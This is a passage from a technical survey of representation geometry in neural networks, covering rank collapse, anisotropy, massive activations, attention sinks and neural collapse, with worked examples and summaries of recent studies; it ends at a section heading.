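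Vision models vary more. Dovonon and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity of tokens, their effective rank, and their ratio of high to low frequencies. In classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, tokens became more alike with depth, though effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a small transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, similarity fell with depth, while effective rank and the frequency ratio rose. In a BERT model trained on a small computing budget, token similarity alternately rose and fell.

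Tokens can have high cosine similarity and still differ if they share a large offset. Suppose two tokens are m + e and m − e, where m is perpendicular to e and three times as long. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, but after subtracting the mean m it is −1. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) found this kind of offset in three sizes of vision transformer. Raw similarity was high in most layers, and subtracting each image's mean token removed the high baseline.

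The best evidence of actual merging concerns groups of tokens. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* plots the similarity between pairs of tokens in GPT-2 Medium, trained on Wikipedia articles, and in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Both models had skip connections and feed-forward blocks, yet the most common similarity was 1 in every layer shown. When the researchers let each layer reuse attention scores from earlier layers, the peak at 1 disappeared and GPT-2's predictions improved, though the change may also have helped for other reasons. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) finds that some forms of token collapse benefit the task, so merging isn't necessarily a defect.

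The same Hopfield study also included small vision transformers trained without skip connections. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 64 per cent with two layers, then fell to 49 per cent with eight layers and to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, with twelve.

### Language models collapsed on purpose

Hofmann and Mäder studied what full collapse does to a language model and whether training can undo it. They trained models with 12 and 24 layers (about 9 and 11 million parameters) on educational web text. They lowered the skip weight α from 1 at step 1,500 to 0.02 at step 3,000. They counted a network as collapsed when the stable rank of the last layer's centred token matrix fell below 1.5. The stable rank was nearly 8 in healthy networks.

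Collapse required an almost complete loss of the skip connection. In preliminary runs, no network collapsed with α held above 0.03. With α at 1, neither strong weight decay nor larger initial weights caused a collapse. In 24 of 26 healthy runs, the rank fell briefly below the threshold within the first 160 steps and then recovered.

The collapsed networks' loss, a logarithmic measure of prediction error, was 7.55 to 7.63 nats, close to the 7.64 nats of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. The healthy networks had losses 1.73 to 1.94 nats lower than the collapsed ones. Attention in the collapsed networks had become nearly uniform, and none of them recovered in another 4,000 steps with α kept at 0.02.

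Hofmann and Mäder tried to repair collapsed transformers by adding terms to the training loss that rewarded token diversity. The first term's gradient shrank as the rank approached 1, the second's did not, and a third term penalised cosine similarity. None worked, even at up to ten times the original strength. The second term's gradient was about 9 per cent as large as the main task's, so a weak gradient alone doesn't explain the failure. That term restored some diversity in the first layer, but later layers averaged it away again. The query and key weights had to change to stop the averaging, but they received almost no gradient from the main task, as Noci and colleagues had derived for untrained networks.

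Gradually restoring the skip connection by raising α back to 1 returned all 18 collapsed networks to their earlier rank. Setting α to 1 at once increased the gradient on the query and key weights at least ten-million-fold before any weight had changed. A small increase in α often wasn't enough. In the main experiment, 2 of 8 networks recovered at α = 0.1, 7 at 0.3 and all 8 at 0.6. Delay also made recovery less likely, and none of the 24-layer networks recovered at α = 0.3 after 500 or more extra steps in collapse.

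Even after the rank recovered, the loss stayed 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy network at the same step. Training time lost during the collapse may explain part of this gap. In a separate test, the researchers left the skip connection intact and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The rank collapsed within ten steps and later recovered without treatment in all eight networks, but their loss ended 0.86 to 1.04 nats above that of networks trained without the burst.

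### Full and partial collapse under inspection

The fully collapsed networks predicted text less than 0.1 nats better than token frequencies alone, so they did almost no reasoning that a probe or an attribution could miss. These models were tiny, but a model of any size must tell tokens apart to predict text well. Full collapse is therefore an unlikely explanation when a capable model has a very low measured rank at some layer. A shared offset, a single long vector or a partial merging of tokens is more plausible. A normal rank also doesn't show that a network works normally, since the recovered networks had lasting damage.

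Partial collapse matters more for inspection, because a model can merge some tokens and still compute with the others. If two token vectors have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, they differ only in length, and the normalisation before the next block removes that difference. A probe could still detect it in the raw stream, but not in the normalised vectors. At a similarity of 0.99, the part of one vector perpendicular to the other still has 14 per cent of its length, so a faint distinction survives normalisation. A plot of similarities would barely separate these two cases.

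## Anisotropy and the very large activations behind much of it

Trained models commonly have shared offsets and single very long vectors, which are two likely reasons for a low measured rank. Researchers have studied both under the name anisotropy.

### Two meanings of anisotropy

Vectors are isotropic when they spread evenly in all directions. They can be anisotropic because they share an offset, so that they all point roughly the same way and any two have a high cosine similarity. They can also be anisotropic because their variance around the average lies mostly along a few directions.

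| | Shared offset | Concentrated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | (10,1,0), (10,−1,0), (10,0,1), (10,0,−1) | (10,1), (10,−1), (−10,1), (−10,−1) |
| Exact rank | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Mean cosine, raw | 0.99 | −0.33 |
| Mean cosine, centred | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Variance along the top direction | 50% | 99% |

Subtracting the average removes the offset from the first set and leaves an even spread. It does not change the second set, whose average is already zero. Both sets have full exact rank, so neither kind of anisotropy implies rank collapse.

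The centred mean cosine has to be the same in both columns. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that K centred vectors of equal length always have a mean cosine of −1/(K − 1), because they sum to zero. A mean cosine can reveal an offset in raw vectors, but after centring it gives no information about how the variance is spread, which has to be measured from the singular values.

### Measurements from GPT-2 to current models

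Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of randomly chosen words from different sentences in three language models. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. But two words from the same sentence were no more similar than two random words. Rank collapse would have made words within a sentence much more similar than random words, so GPT-2's cone is a different phenomenon.

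Two studies from 2021 looked for the source of such high cosines. Biś and colleagues argued that much of the effect is a common shift, since the vectors are closer to isotropic after subtracting their mean. Timkey and van Schijndel reported that a few dimensions of GPT-2's vectors take extremely large values. One such dimension can dominate the cosine. For example, if two vectors have 100 unrelated entries of +1 or −1, plus an entry of 30 in both, their cosine is about 0.9, compared with about 0 without the large entry. Centring removes the large entry if it is a shared offset, the same in all vectors, but doesn't help if the entry varies, because the variance is then concentrated in that dimension.

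*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the offset directly, using one average vector for each vocabulary item. In GPT-2, the length of the overall mean grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The items' distance from the mean is about 0.8 times this length in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times in the last. If the deviations were perpendicular to the mean and to each other, the cosine between two items would be 1/(1 + r²), where r is the ratio of that distance to the mean's length. This gives 0.61 for the early and middle layers and 0.92 for the last. These values roughly match Ethayarajh's, although Ethayarajh compared single occurrences of words. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.7.

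In current models, a high mean cosine can occur with or without variance concentrated in a few dimensions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages through 21 language models. In the layers where the models mixed languages most, the mean cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both reached 0.99, and both have 4,096 dimensions. But capturing 98 per cent of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and only 2 in Qwen3-8B, the smallest number the method allowed. A linear probe could still identify the language of a text from Qwen3-8B's remaining components.

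Sample matrices can have a large offset too. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) took one vector for each of 169 demographic groups from a language model. The length of the mean vector was 95 per cent of the average length of the individual vectors. After centring, the first three components accounted for 31, 20 and 12 per cent of the variance, so the groups differed in several directions. Centring raised the overall correlation with survey data from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered it within the three types of group tested. So removing an offset doesn't always make the geometry more informative.

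The vectors that individual layers add to the residual stream are also anisotropic. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that a Llama layer's vectors cluster in about 500 to 800 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

The length of the mean vector can mislead on its own because it also depends on the scale of the embeddings. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) describes the input embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than those of four other models because their mean has length 22, compared with 0.35 or less for the others. But the mean cosine of the GPT-OSS-120B embeddings is only 0.05, so most of that length reflects the scale of the table. SmolLM2-135M has a much shorter mean, of length 2.2, but a higher mean cosine of 0.45.

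### The dispute over the cause

Some explanations start from how training shapes the tables of token vectors. Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that the dominant directions in word embeddings encode word frequency more than meaning. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar narrowing of the vectors in text-generation models, which they called representation degeneration. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that the output vectors one model uses to score candidate next tokens have an average cosine of 0.52 with their mean. It cites Biś and colleagues for the view that training with the softmax causes this alignment.

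The softmax gradient shows how this could happen. Let h be the model's final vector and pⱼ the probability it gives to token j. If token i is correct, a step of plain gradient descent moves its output vector by a multiple of (1 − pᵢ)h and every other token's by the same multiple of −pⱼh. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so if the final vectors share a direction, its output vector keeps drifting the opposite way.

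These moves add up to zero, however, so plain gradient descent can't shift the average vector in a table used only for output. Adam, a widely used optimiser, can shift it because it divides each update by the recent size of that entry's gradient. On the first step, this makes all moves equally large. With three tokens, one vector then moves along h's signs and two move against them, so the average moves. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proposed Adam as a cause in 2025, and their variant, Coupled Adam, suppresses anisotropy.

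Other explanations place the cause of anisotropy in the network's layers. Ethayarajh found that almost all hidden layers were more anisotropic than the input layer and suggested that combining words with their context causes this. In 2024, Godey and colleagues attributed anisotropy to self-attention. Measurements from the Qwen3 family support a cause inside the layers. Shravan measured a mean cosine similarity of only 0.02 between the input embeddings of Qwen3-32B, whereas the hidden vectors of the smaller Qwen3-8B reach 0.99.

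Anisotropy doesn't require attention, however. ELMo, one of the three models Ethayarajh studied, is a recurrent network without attention, and its hidden layers were also anisotropic. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) studied Mamba-130M, which also lacks attention and updates a running state with each token. The final states of different sentences had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.999. Wagh and Singh suggest that the update repeatedly shrinks the old state and adds new content in nearly the same direction for every input. When they averaged the model's token outputs instead, the mean cosine similarity was 0.997 on one set of sentences and 0.45 on another.

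The papers disagree partly because they study different vectors. The softmax and Adam explain a shift in the token tables, while the Qwen3 figures suggest that most of the offset in hidden vectors can arise later. Attention may contribute to that offset, but other architectures, such as ELMo and Mamba, also produce one.

### How massive activations arise

In some models, most of the concentrated variance comes from a single token. A massive activation is a value hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, usually on the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these activations through the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, skip connections carry them through the middle layers, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and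 feed-forward blocks, they enter at block 4 and disappear at block 62.

The early block responsible is a feed-forward block that multiplies two linear functions of its input. For the few output entries that become massive in Llama 2 7B, the result is approximately

output ≈ λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a fixed trigger direction and λ is a large constant. These entries share almost the same s, so they become massive together and in nearly fixed proportions. Tokens that don't align with s are hardly affected.

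The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token towards s. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary item in the first position in seven models, and over 98 per cent produced a massive activation. Full stops and line breaks can also produce one later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

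*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activation in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where normalisation and the feed-forward block both amplify the first token. After that layer, the token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single entry of the feed-forward block's input switches the massive activation on. It also argues that an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models, so the exact mechanism is still unsettled.

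Normalisation then hides most of what distinguishes one first token from another. When a few entries are in the thousands, rescaling the vector shrinks entries of ordinary size to almost nothing, so the next block receives nearly the same vector whatever the first token was. The residual stream still carries the smaller entries at their original size.

### One long token and the rank of the whole matrix

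Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one such token can make a whole token matrix look compressed. Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The largest singular value then satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest sum of the rows' squared coordinates along any single direction. Along the first token's direction, that sum is M + αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

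Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower limit on the top direction's share:

p = (M + αR)/(M + R)

For a given share, the entropy H is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the rank. This gives

H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

provided p is at least 1/r, which is true for any very long first token. As M grows, p approaches 1 and the limit on the entropy approaches zero.

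Suppose a text has one token of length 1,000 and 100 tokens of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 100, α is 0 and p is 0.9999. The entropy of the squared spectrum is 0.0015 nats, which corresponds to an effective rank of 1.0015. Without the long token, the entropy is 4.6 nats and the effective rank is 100. The 100 short tokens are identical in both calculations, so the low effective rank is due entirely to the long token.

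Centring makes this worse if the long token is still included. The average has a component of 9.9 along the long token's direction, so subtracting it gives every ordinary token a component of −9.9. This raises the cosine between any two ordinary tokens from 0 to 0.99. Removing very long tokens before centring avoids this problem.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the effect in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values both as bits and as normalised entropy. An entropy of 0.5 means an effective rank of 1.4 if it is in bits, or 10 for a 100-token text if it is a fraction of the maximum. Either way, the tokens were still far from evenly spread, which a shared offset could explain because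 the matrix was uncentred.

Other models reach the same state differently. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the massive activation in stages, so ablating one stage removes only part of the compression. In Gemma 7B, all token vectors start with large norms, and the model shrinks all but the one with the massive activation.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines how very large activations distort sparse autoencoders, another inspection tool, and reports the effect of leaving the first token out of the calculation.

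| Model | First component's share of variance, all tokens | Without first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, the concentration came almost entirely from first tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of it remained without them, possibly because other tokens' activation vectors are also very long. Wang and colleagues' result for the same model supports this explanation. They discarded tokens with extremely long vectors and found a high effective rank, around 90 per cent of the model's dimensions. Their measure could not have exceeded about 81 per cent if one component had still held 91 per cent of the variance. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies may have used different layers. Gemma-2-2B had little concentration even with first tokens included.

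### Attention sinks with and without massive activations

Massive activations usually occur on the tokens that act as attention sinks. After normalisation, the representation of such a token is nearly constant, so its key is nearly constant too. A head can learn queries that match this key better than any other, so its attention goes to the first token by default. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the massive activation reduced the share of heads with a sink on the first token from 85–100 per cent to zero.

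Models trained without massive activations still develop attention sinks. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the normalisation.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
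| A bounded function applied to each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The two results are compatible. LLaMA3 8B learned to use massive activations to create its attention sinks, so removing those activations from the trained model destroys the sinks. A model that can't form massive activations during training learns another way to single out the first token.

The size of the attention heads matters more for sinks. The sink ratio rose from 4.1 per cent with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0 per cent with 128. Sun and colleagues explain that larger heads have more room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. Adding gates that depend on the current input nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations, with little effect on perplexity.

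### Whether the middle layers compress information

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose a broader theory that models mix information between tokens in roughly the first fifth of their layers, compress it until about 85 per cent of the way through, and refine their predictions in the remaining layers.

The evidence for reduced mixing is good. Attention is widely spread in the early layers, with an average score above 0.7, but the score drops to 0.3–0.4 when massive activations appear. The score is computed from the attention weights, so it doesn't depend on the lengths of the token vectors.

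The evidence for compression is weaker, because low entropy in the middle layers may come only from the first token. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) also locates a bottleneck at the layer where the effective rank of a covariance matrix between token positions is lowest. A single token with a very large norm could produce this minimum by itself, so the measure supports the theory only if it excludes or rescales that token.

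A second argument for compression, though not a conclusive one, is that middle layers work well as text embeddings. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that performance peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the models, and Skean and colleagues found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly all of 32 embedding tasks. A model can also make a property easier to extract by rearranging information without discarding any, as Alain and Bengio's image networks did.

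Skean and colleagues attribute the drop in entropy to the training objective, because the drop is pronounced in models that predict the next token and mild in BERT, which sees text on both sides. In transformers, however, that objective comes with a causal mask, which also starts the process that gives the first token a massive activation. Mamba, which has no such mask, also changes markedly in its middle layers, so the mask can't explain every case.

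Sun and colleagues' models with much smaller activations predicted text as well as the standard model, so a model doesn't need extreme values to predict well. Shi and colleagues slightly improved Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.8 to 54.3 per cent by masking entries that help keep the massive activation's direction fixed.

The late layers give another reason to doubt that much is lost. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues read answers to multiple-choice questions directly from each layer. In the larger models, accuracy stayed nearly flat until 40 to 60 per cent of the way through and then rose sharply. Later layers receive the prompt only through the residual stream, so any detail of the prompt they use must have passed through the middle layers in some token's vector.

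## Neural collapse in classifiers and its weaker form in language models

Neural collapse is the tendency of long training to push an image classifier's last hidden layer towards producing the same vector for every image of a class. The layer can lose the other differences between images without raising the training loss because, unlike the middle layers of a language model, it feeds only the output layer, which predicts only the class.

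### Four properties of a collapsed classifier

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept training after the networks classified essentially every training image correctly. Four regularities emerged in the last hidden layer. Let μ_c be the average of that layer's vectors over the training images in class c, m_c be μ_c minus the mean of all C class averages, and w_c be the output layer's weights for class c.

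- Variability collapse (NC1): the vector of every training image converges on its class average.
- Even spread (NC2): the vectors m_c approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
- Alignment (NC3): each w_c comes to point the same way as m_c, with the same ratio of lengths for every class.
- Nearest mean (NC4): the network picks the class whose average is closest to the image's vector.

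The original measure of variability is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C → 0

where Σ_W is the covariance of the vectors around their own class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. For each principal direction of the class averages, this divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, and then it adds up the ratios. Directions in which the class averages don't differ never enter the sum. The measure can therefore reach zero while images of one class still differ in those directions.

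Even spread means that for every pair of classes c and j,

(m_c · m_j) / (‖m_c‖ ‖m_j‖) → −1/(C − 1)

With three classes, the m_c could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each pair has a cosine of −0.5, which is −1/(3 − 1). The three vectors lie in a plane because they sum to zero, so each is minus the sum of the other two. In the same way, C centred averages span at most C − 1 dimensions. Four classes form a tetrahedron, and ten classes span nine dimensions however wide the layer is. After full collapse with classes of equal size, the centred sample matrix has C − 1 nonzero singular values, all equal, so its exact, stable and effective ranks are all C − 1.

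Centring alone fixes the average pairwise cosine of equally long vectors, so the condition has to hold for every pair, not just on average. Four vectors from the centre of a square to its corners have pairwise cosines of 0 and −1, which average −1/3. This is the same average as for a tetrahedron, where every pair has a cosine of −1/3.

The nearest-mean rule follows from even spread and alignment. If h is an image's vector measured from the overall mean, its squared distance to the class mean m_c is ‖h‖² − 2m_c·h + ‖m_c‖². Even spread gives the class means equal length, so only the middle term varies between classes, and the nearest mean is the one with the largest m_c·h. Because of alignment, that class also gets the highest score, provided the output layer's biases are equal across classes.

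### The standard derivation and its missing data

The usual explanation leaves out the network. The unconstrained features model treats the last-layer vector hᵢ of each training example as a free variable, as if training could set it directly. As *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* writes it, training then minimises

−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + (λ/2)(Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖²)

where N is the number of examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, p is the softmax of the scores w_c·hᵢ, and λ sets a penalty on long vectors.

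Variability collapse follows from strict convexity. With the output weights held fixed, each hᵢ appears only in its own loss and penalty. The sum of these two terms is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, whose position depends only on the label. All examples with label c therefore end at the same vector, h_c.

To derive the other properties, let the margin of class c over class j be (w_c − w_j)·h_c. The loss for class c is log(1 + Σ e^(−margin)). For a given average margin, this loss is lowest when all the margins are equal. If the classes are equally large, the average margin is proportional to Σ_c (w_c − w̄)·h_c, where w̄ is the mean of the output weights. For given total lengths, this sum is largest when w̄ is zero and every w_c is the same multiple of h_c (alignment). The margins are then equal only if ‖h_c‖² − h_j·h_c is the same for all pairs. Swapping c and j shows that all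 the lengths are equal, so all the angles are too. The argument holds only if there are at least C − 1 dimensions and λ is small enough that the vectors don't all shrink to zero. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, every global optimum has this form.

This argument doesn't use the images, so it would still hold if someone shuffled the training labels at random, even though a network trained on those labels would be useless on new images. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, say the main justification for the unconstrained features model is that a large enough network can produce almost any set of vectors. They object that the model can't connect collapse to test error and that its training path differs from a real network's.

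Wu and Mondelli instead keep the inputs in their model, analysing a three-layer network with a very wide first layer and a squared-error loss. They prove that wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, the last-layer vectors nearly equal a fixed linear function of the labels, so the vectors for examples of one class nearly coincide. Gradient training reaches such points, and for some well-separated kinds of data the test error also vanishes. Variability collapse is a more robust prediction than even spread or alignment. The proof covers only variability collapse, and Wu and Mondelli cite a result that the best solutions in deeper versions of the unconstrained model keep it but lose the other two, because those versions favour an even lower rank.

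### How far collapse goes on training data

Neural collapse is clearest with small datasets and long training. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026) trained plain networks with six hidden layers for 300 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives Papyan's variability measure and the distance from a perfectly even spread, both in the last hidden layer.

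| Dataset | Variability, start → end | Distance from even spread, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.70 → 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.84 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.01 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 1.27 → 0.19 |

Variability almost disappeared, while the class averages only moved part of the way to an even spread.

Collapse is less complete on larger datasets and with ordinary training times. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) divides the spread of each class by the length of its average vector, and gets about 0.00075 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but 0.33 on ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked an image network and a BERT text classifier through standard training runs on two datasets each. Variability dropped in the first few epochs and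 then stayed roughly constant, near its level on held-out data. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues more broadly that inspection of feature layers doesn't support the collapse hypothesis. That claim is too broad for the small datasets above, but a classifier that someone downloads and probes may well be far from collapse.

### The dispute over new data

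Analysts usually probe a network with new inputs, so it matters whether the representations of these inputs collapse too. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, say they do not. They define collapse as the limit of training forever on a training set of fixed, finite size. In weak test collapse, every new input is mapped to one of C points. In strong test collapse, it is mapped to the point of its correct class (strictly, its most probable class). Hui and colleagues consider strong collapse infeasible because it would have to hold even for a training set of ten examples, which would then be enough to learn the best possible classifier.

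Researchers trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps. They divided the variance within classes by the variance between class averages, counting all directions. On training data this ratio came close to zero in many cases, though not for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On test data it never became negligible. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test ratio fell but the training ratio rose, at least by the time they stopped training.

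Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached the opposite verdict with a measure for pairs of classes:

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Two classes with variance 1 and averages 10 apart have V = 0.01. Galanti and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

V on new data ≤ (V on training data + B)(1 + A)²

where A and B typically shrink in proportion to 1/√m for m training examples per class. In their experiments, V fell during training on both training and test images. It also fell on images from classes absent from training, and ended lower when the network had trained on more classes. For those new classes, however, it mostly stayed well above its value for the original ones.

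Much of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Galanti's bound guarantees a small V only when the training set is large, whereas Hui and colleagues hold the training set's size fixed, which rules out making V small by adding data. A curve that falls and then levels off is consistent with both papers. However, AIhub's interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), about a follow-up paper by Han, Papyan and Donoho, reports collapse on test data "but at a much slower rate", which would suggest that the curve keeps falling.

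Classification errors limit how far within-class variation can fall. If a ten-class network placed every new image exactly on one of ten evenly spread points, but chose a wrong point for 5 per cent of the images in each class, the ratio that Hui and colleagues use would still be 0.12. So for any classifier that makes mistakes, new images of one class keep some differences that a probe can use.

### Collapse in earlier layers

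Earlier layers collapse less than later ones. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits and found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. They call this pattern cascading collapse and present it as preliminary. It is unclear whether the earlier layers would reach zero variability or settle above it.

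Other experiments found the same ordering. In the six-layer networks of Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto, variability fell with depth, and at every layer it fell during training. Galanti and colleagues also found a weaker effect in lower layers. Even when differences between images have faded from the last layer, they may therefore still be easy to read a few layers earlier.

### Language models as classifiers of the next token

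A language model is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Each context belongs to the class of the token that follows it. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which researchers expect collapse and show that language meets none of them. Their examples come from TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Condition | Wu and Papyan's language models |
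|---|---|
| At most one more class than dimensions | 29,233 tokens, at most 1,024 dimensions |
| Classes of equal size | 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| No ambiguous inputs | Over half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three-quarters of those |
| Training past zero error | 1 to 10 epochs, with errors remaining |

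Wu and Papyan trained models with 30 combinations of width and depth, from 3.4 to 205 million parameters, and grouped their last-layer vectors by the token that actually came next. The class averages spread more uniformly over a sphere as models grew, although a strictly even spread was impossible with so many classes. The averages did not line up with the output weights. The nearest-mean rule matched the model's prediction far more often than chance, and the match was closer in larger or longer-trained models.

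Within-class variability also fell with model size and training, but the measure makes this finding hard to interpret. For two tokens, it is

(Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖⁴)

Wu and Papyan's measure is Galanti's V divided once more by the squared distance, to emphasise tokens whose averages lie close together. The extra division makes the result depend on scale, so multiplying every vector by 10 divides the measure by 100 even though the geometry is unchanged. Wu and Papyan also report that class averages grew longer with width and training, which alone would lower the measure. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* retracts a hundredfold trend with model size that an earlier version of the paper had reported, because the extra division had created it. Wu and Papyan's trend may still be real, but the nearest-mean result is stronger evidence because agreement doesn't depend on scale.

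They also tested whether collapse is associated with better prediction when model size is constant, by training 21 copies of one small model and varying only the order of the training data. Nearest-mean agreement and uniform spread each accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in validation loss. Variability accounted for 19 per cent, with a p-value of 0.0485, which is weak evidence of a link because the experiment tested seven properties.

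### Why next-token vectors stay spread out

Scale-free measurements show that large pretrained models are far from collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* measures how much of the variance in vectors from just before the last layer comes from differences between contexts followed by the same token. Under full collapse, this share would be zero. Across 14 models in the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, it is 79 to 91 per cent in 13 models and 69 per cent in GPT-2 XL, whose geometry is unusual. The share shows no consistent trend with model size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

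A good language model can't collapse all the contexts that precede the same token into one vector, because the next token is often ambiguous. After "Once upon a", the word "time" is almost certain, but after "She had no", "idea" and "money" are also plausible. The output layer computes all its probabilities from the last vector, so contexts with different next-token probabilities need different vectors.

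*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* proves a related minimum for a category of two tokens, a and b. Let D be the variance of the vectors over contexts in which one of the two comes next, q̄ the average probability that the model gives to a rather than b, and R an upper limit on the distance between their output weights. If I is the information that the context gives about the choice, then

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

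If context affects the choice, I is above zero and the vectors must spread out. The theorem rules out collapse by category but not by token, since all contexts followed by token a could share one vector and all contexts followed by token b another. The minimum is also loose. For 286 token pairs in four models, the variance of the difference between the two tokens' scores was typically 21 times what the proof requires.

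Long contexts almost never occur twice in the training data, so nearly all have just one recorded next token. For these contexts, the standard theory predicts vectors that reflect only that token. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this prediction on small artificial languages. In the simplest, an input consists of a unique number, a shade such as dark red and a variant of a shape, and the label is one of eight combinations of colour and shape. By epoch 30, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors even when their labels differed. By epoch 10,000, this grouping had weakened and the vectors mostly reflected the label alone. Larger models showed both phases more strongly. The label-only pattern was generally strongest near the output, while grouping by meaning could remain visible in earlier layers.

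Those transformers saw the same 800 inputs thousands of times, and each input determined its label. Language models see most of their text about once, and the next word is often uncertain, so they may never reach the final phase. Zhao and colleagues leave that question open.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* also examines saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, sorting tokens into ten clusters and tracking the share of variance that lies between clusters. This share peaks at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand training steps and falls to 5 to 7 per cent by mid-training. It then grows again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes, whereas in the artificial languages the grouping by meaning faded without recovering.

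## What a collapsed classifier still encodes

Trained classifiers never fully reach neural collapse, so their representations of images with the same label still vary. In some networks, this variation reflects real differences between the images. But later layers can also make classes that were absent from training harder to tell apart. Whether a probe finds a distinction in those layers seems to depend partly on whether the training task required it.

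### Ten classes inside five clusters

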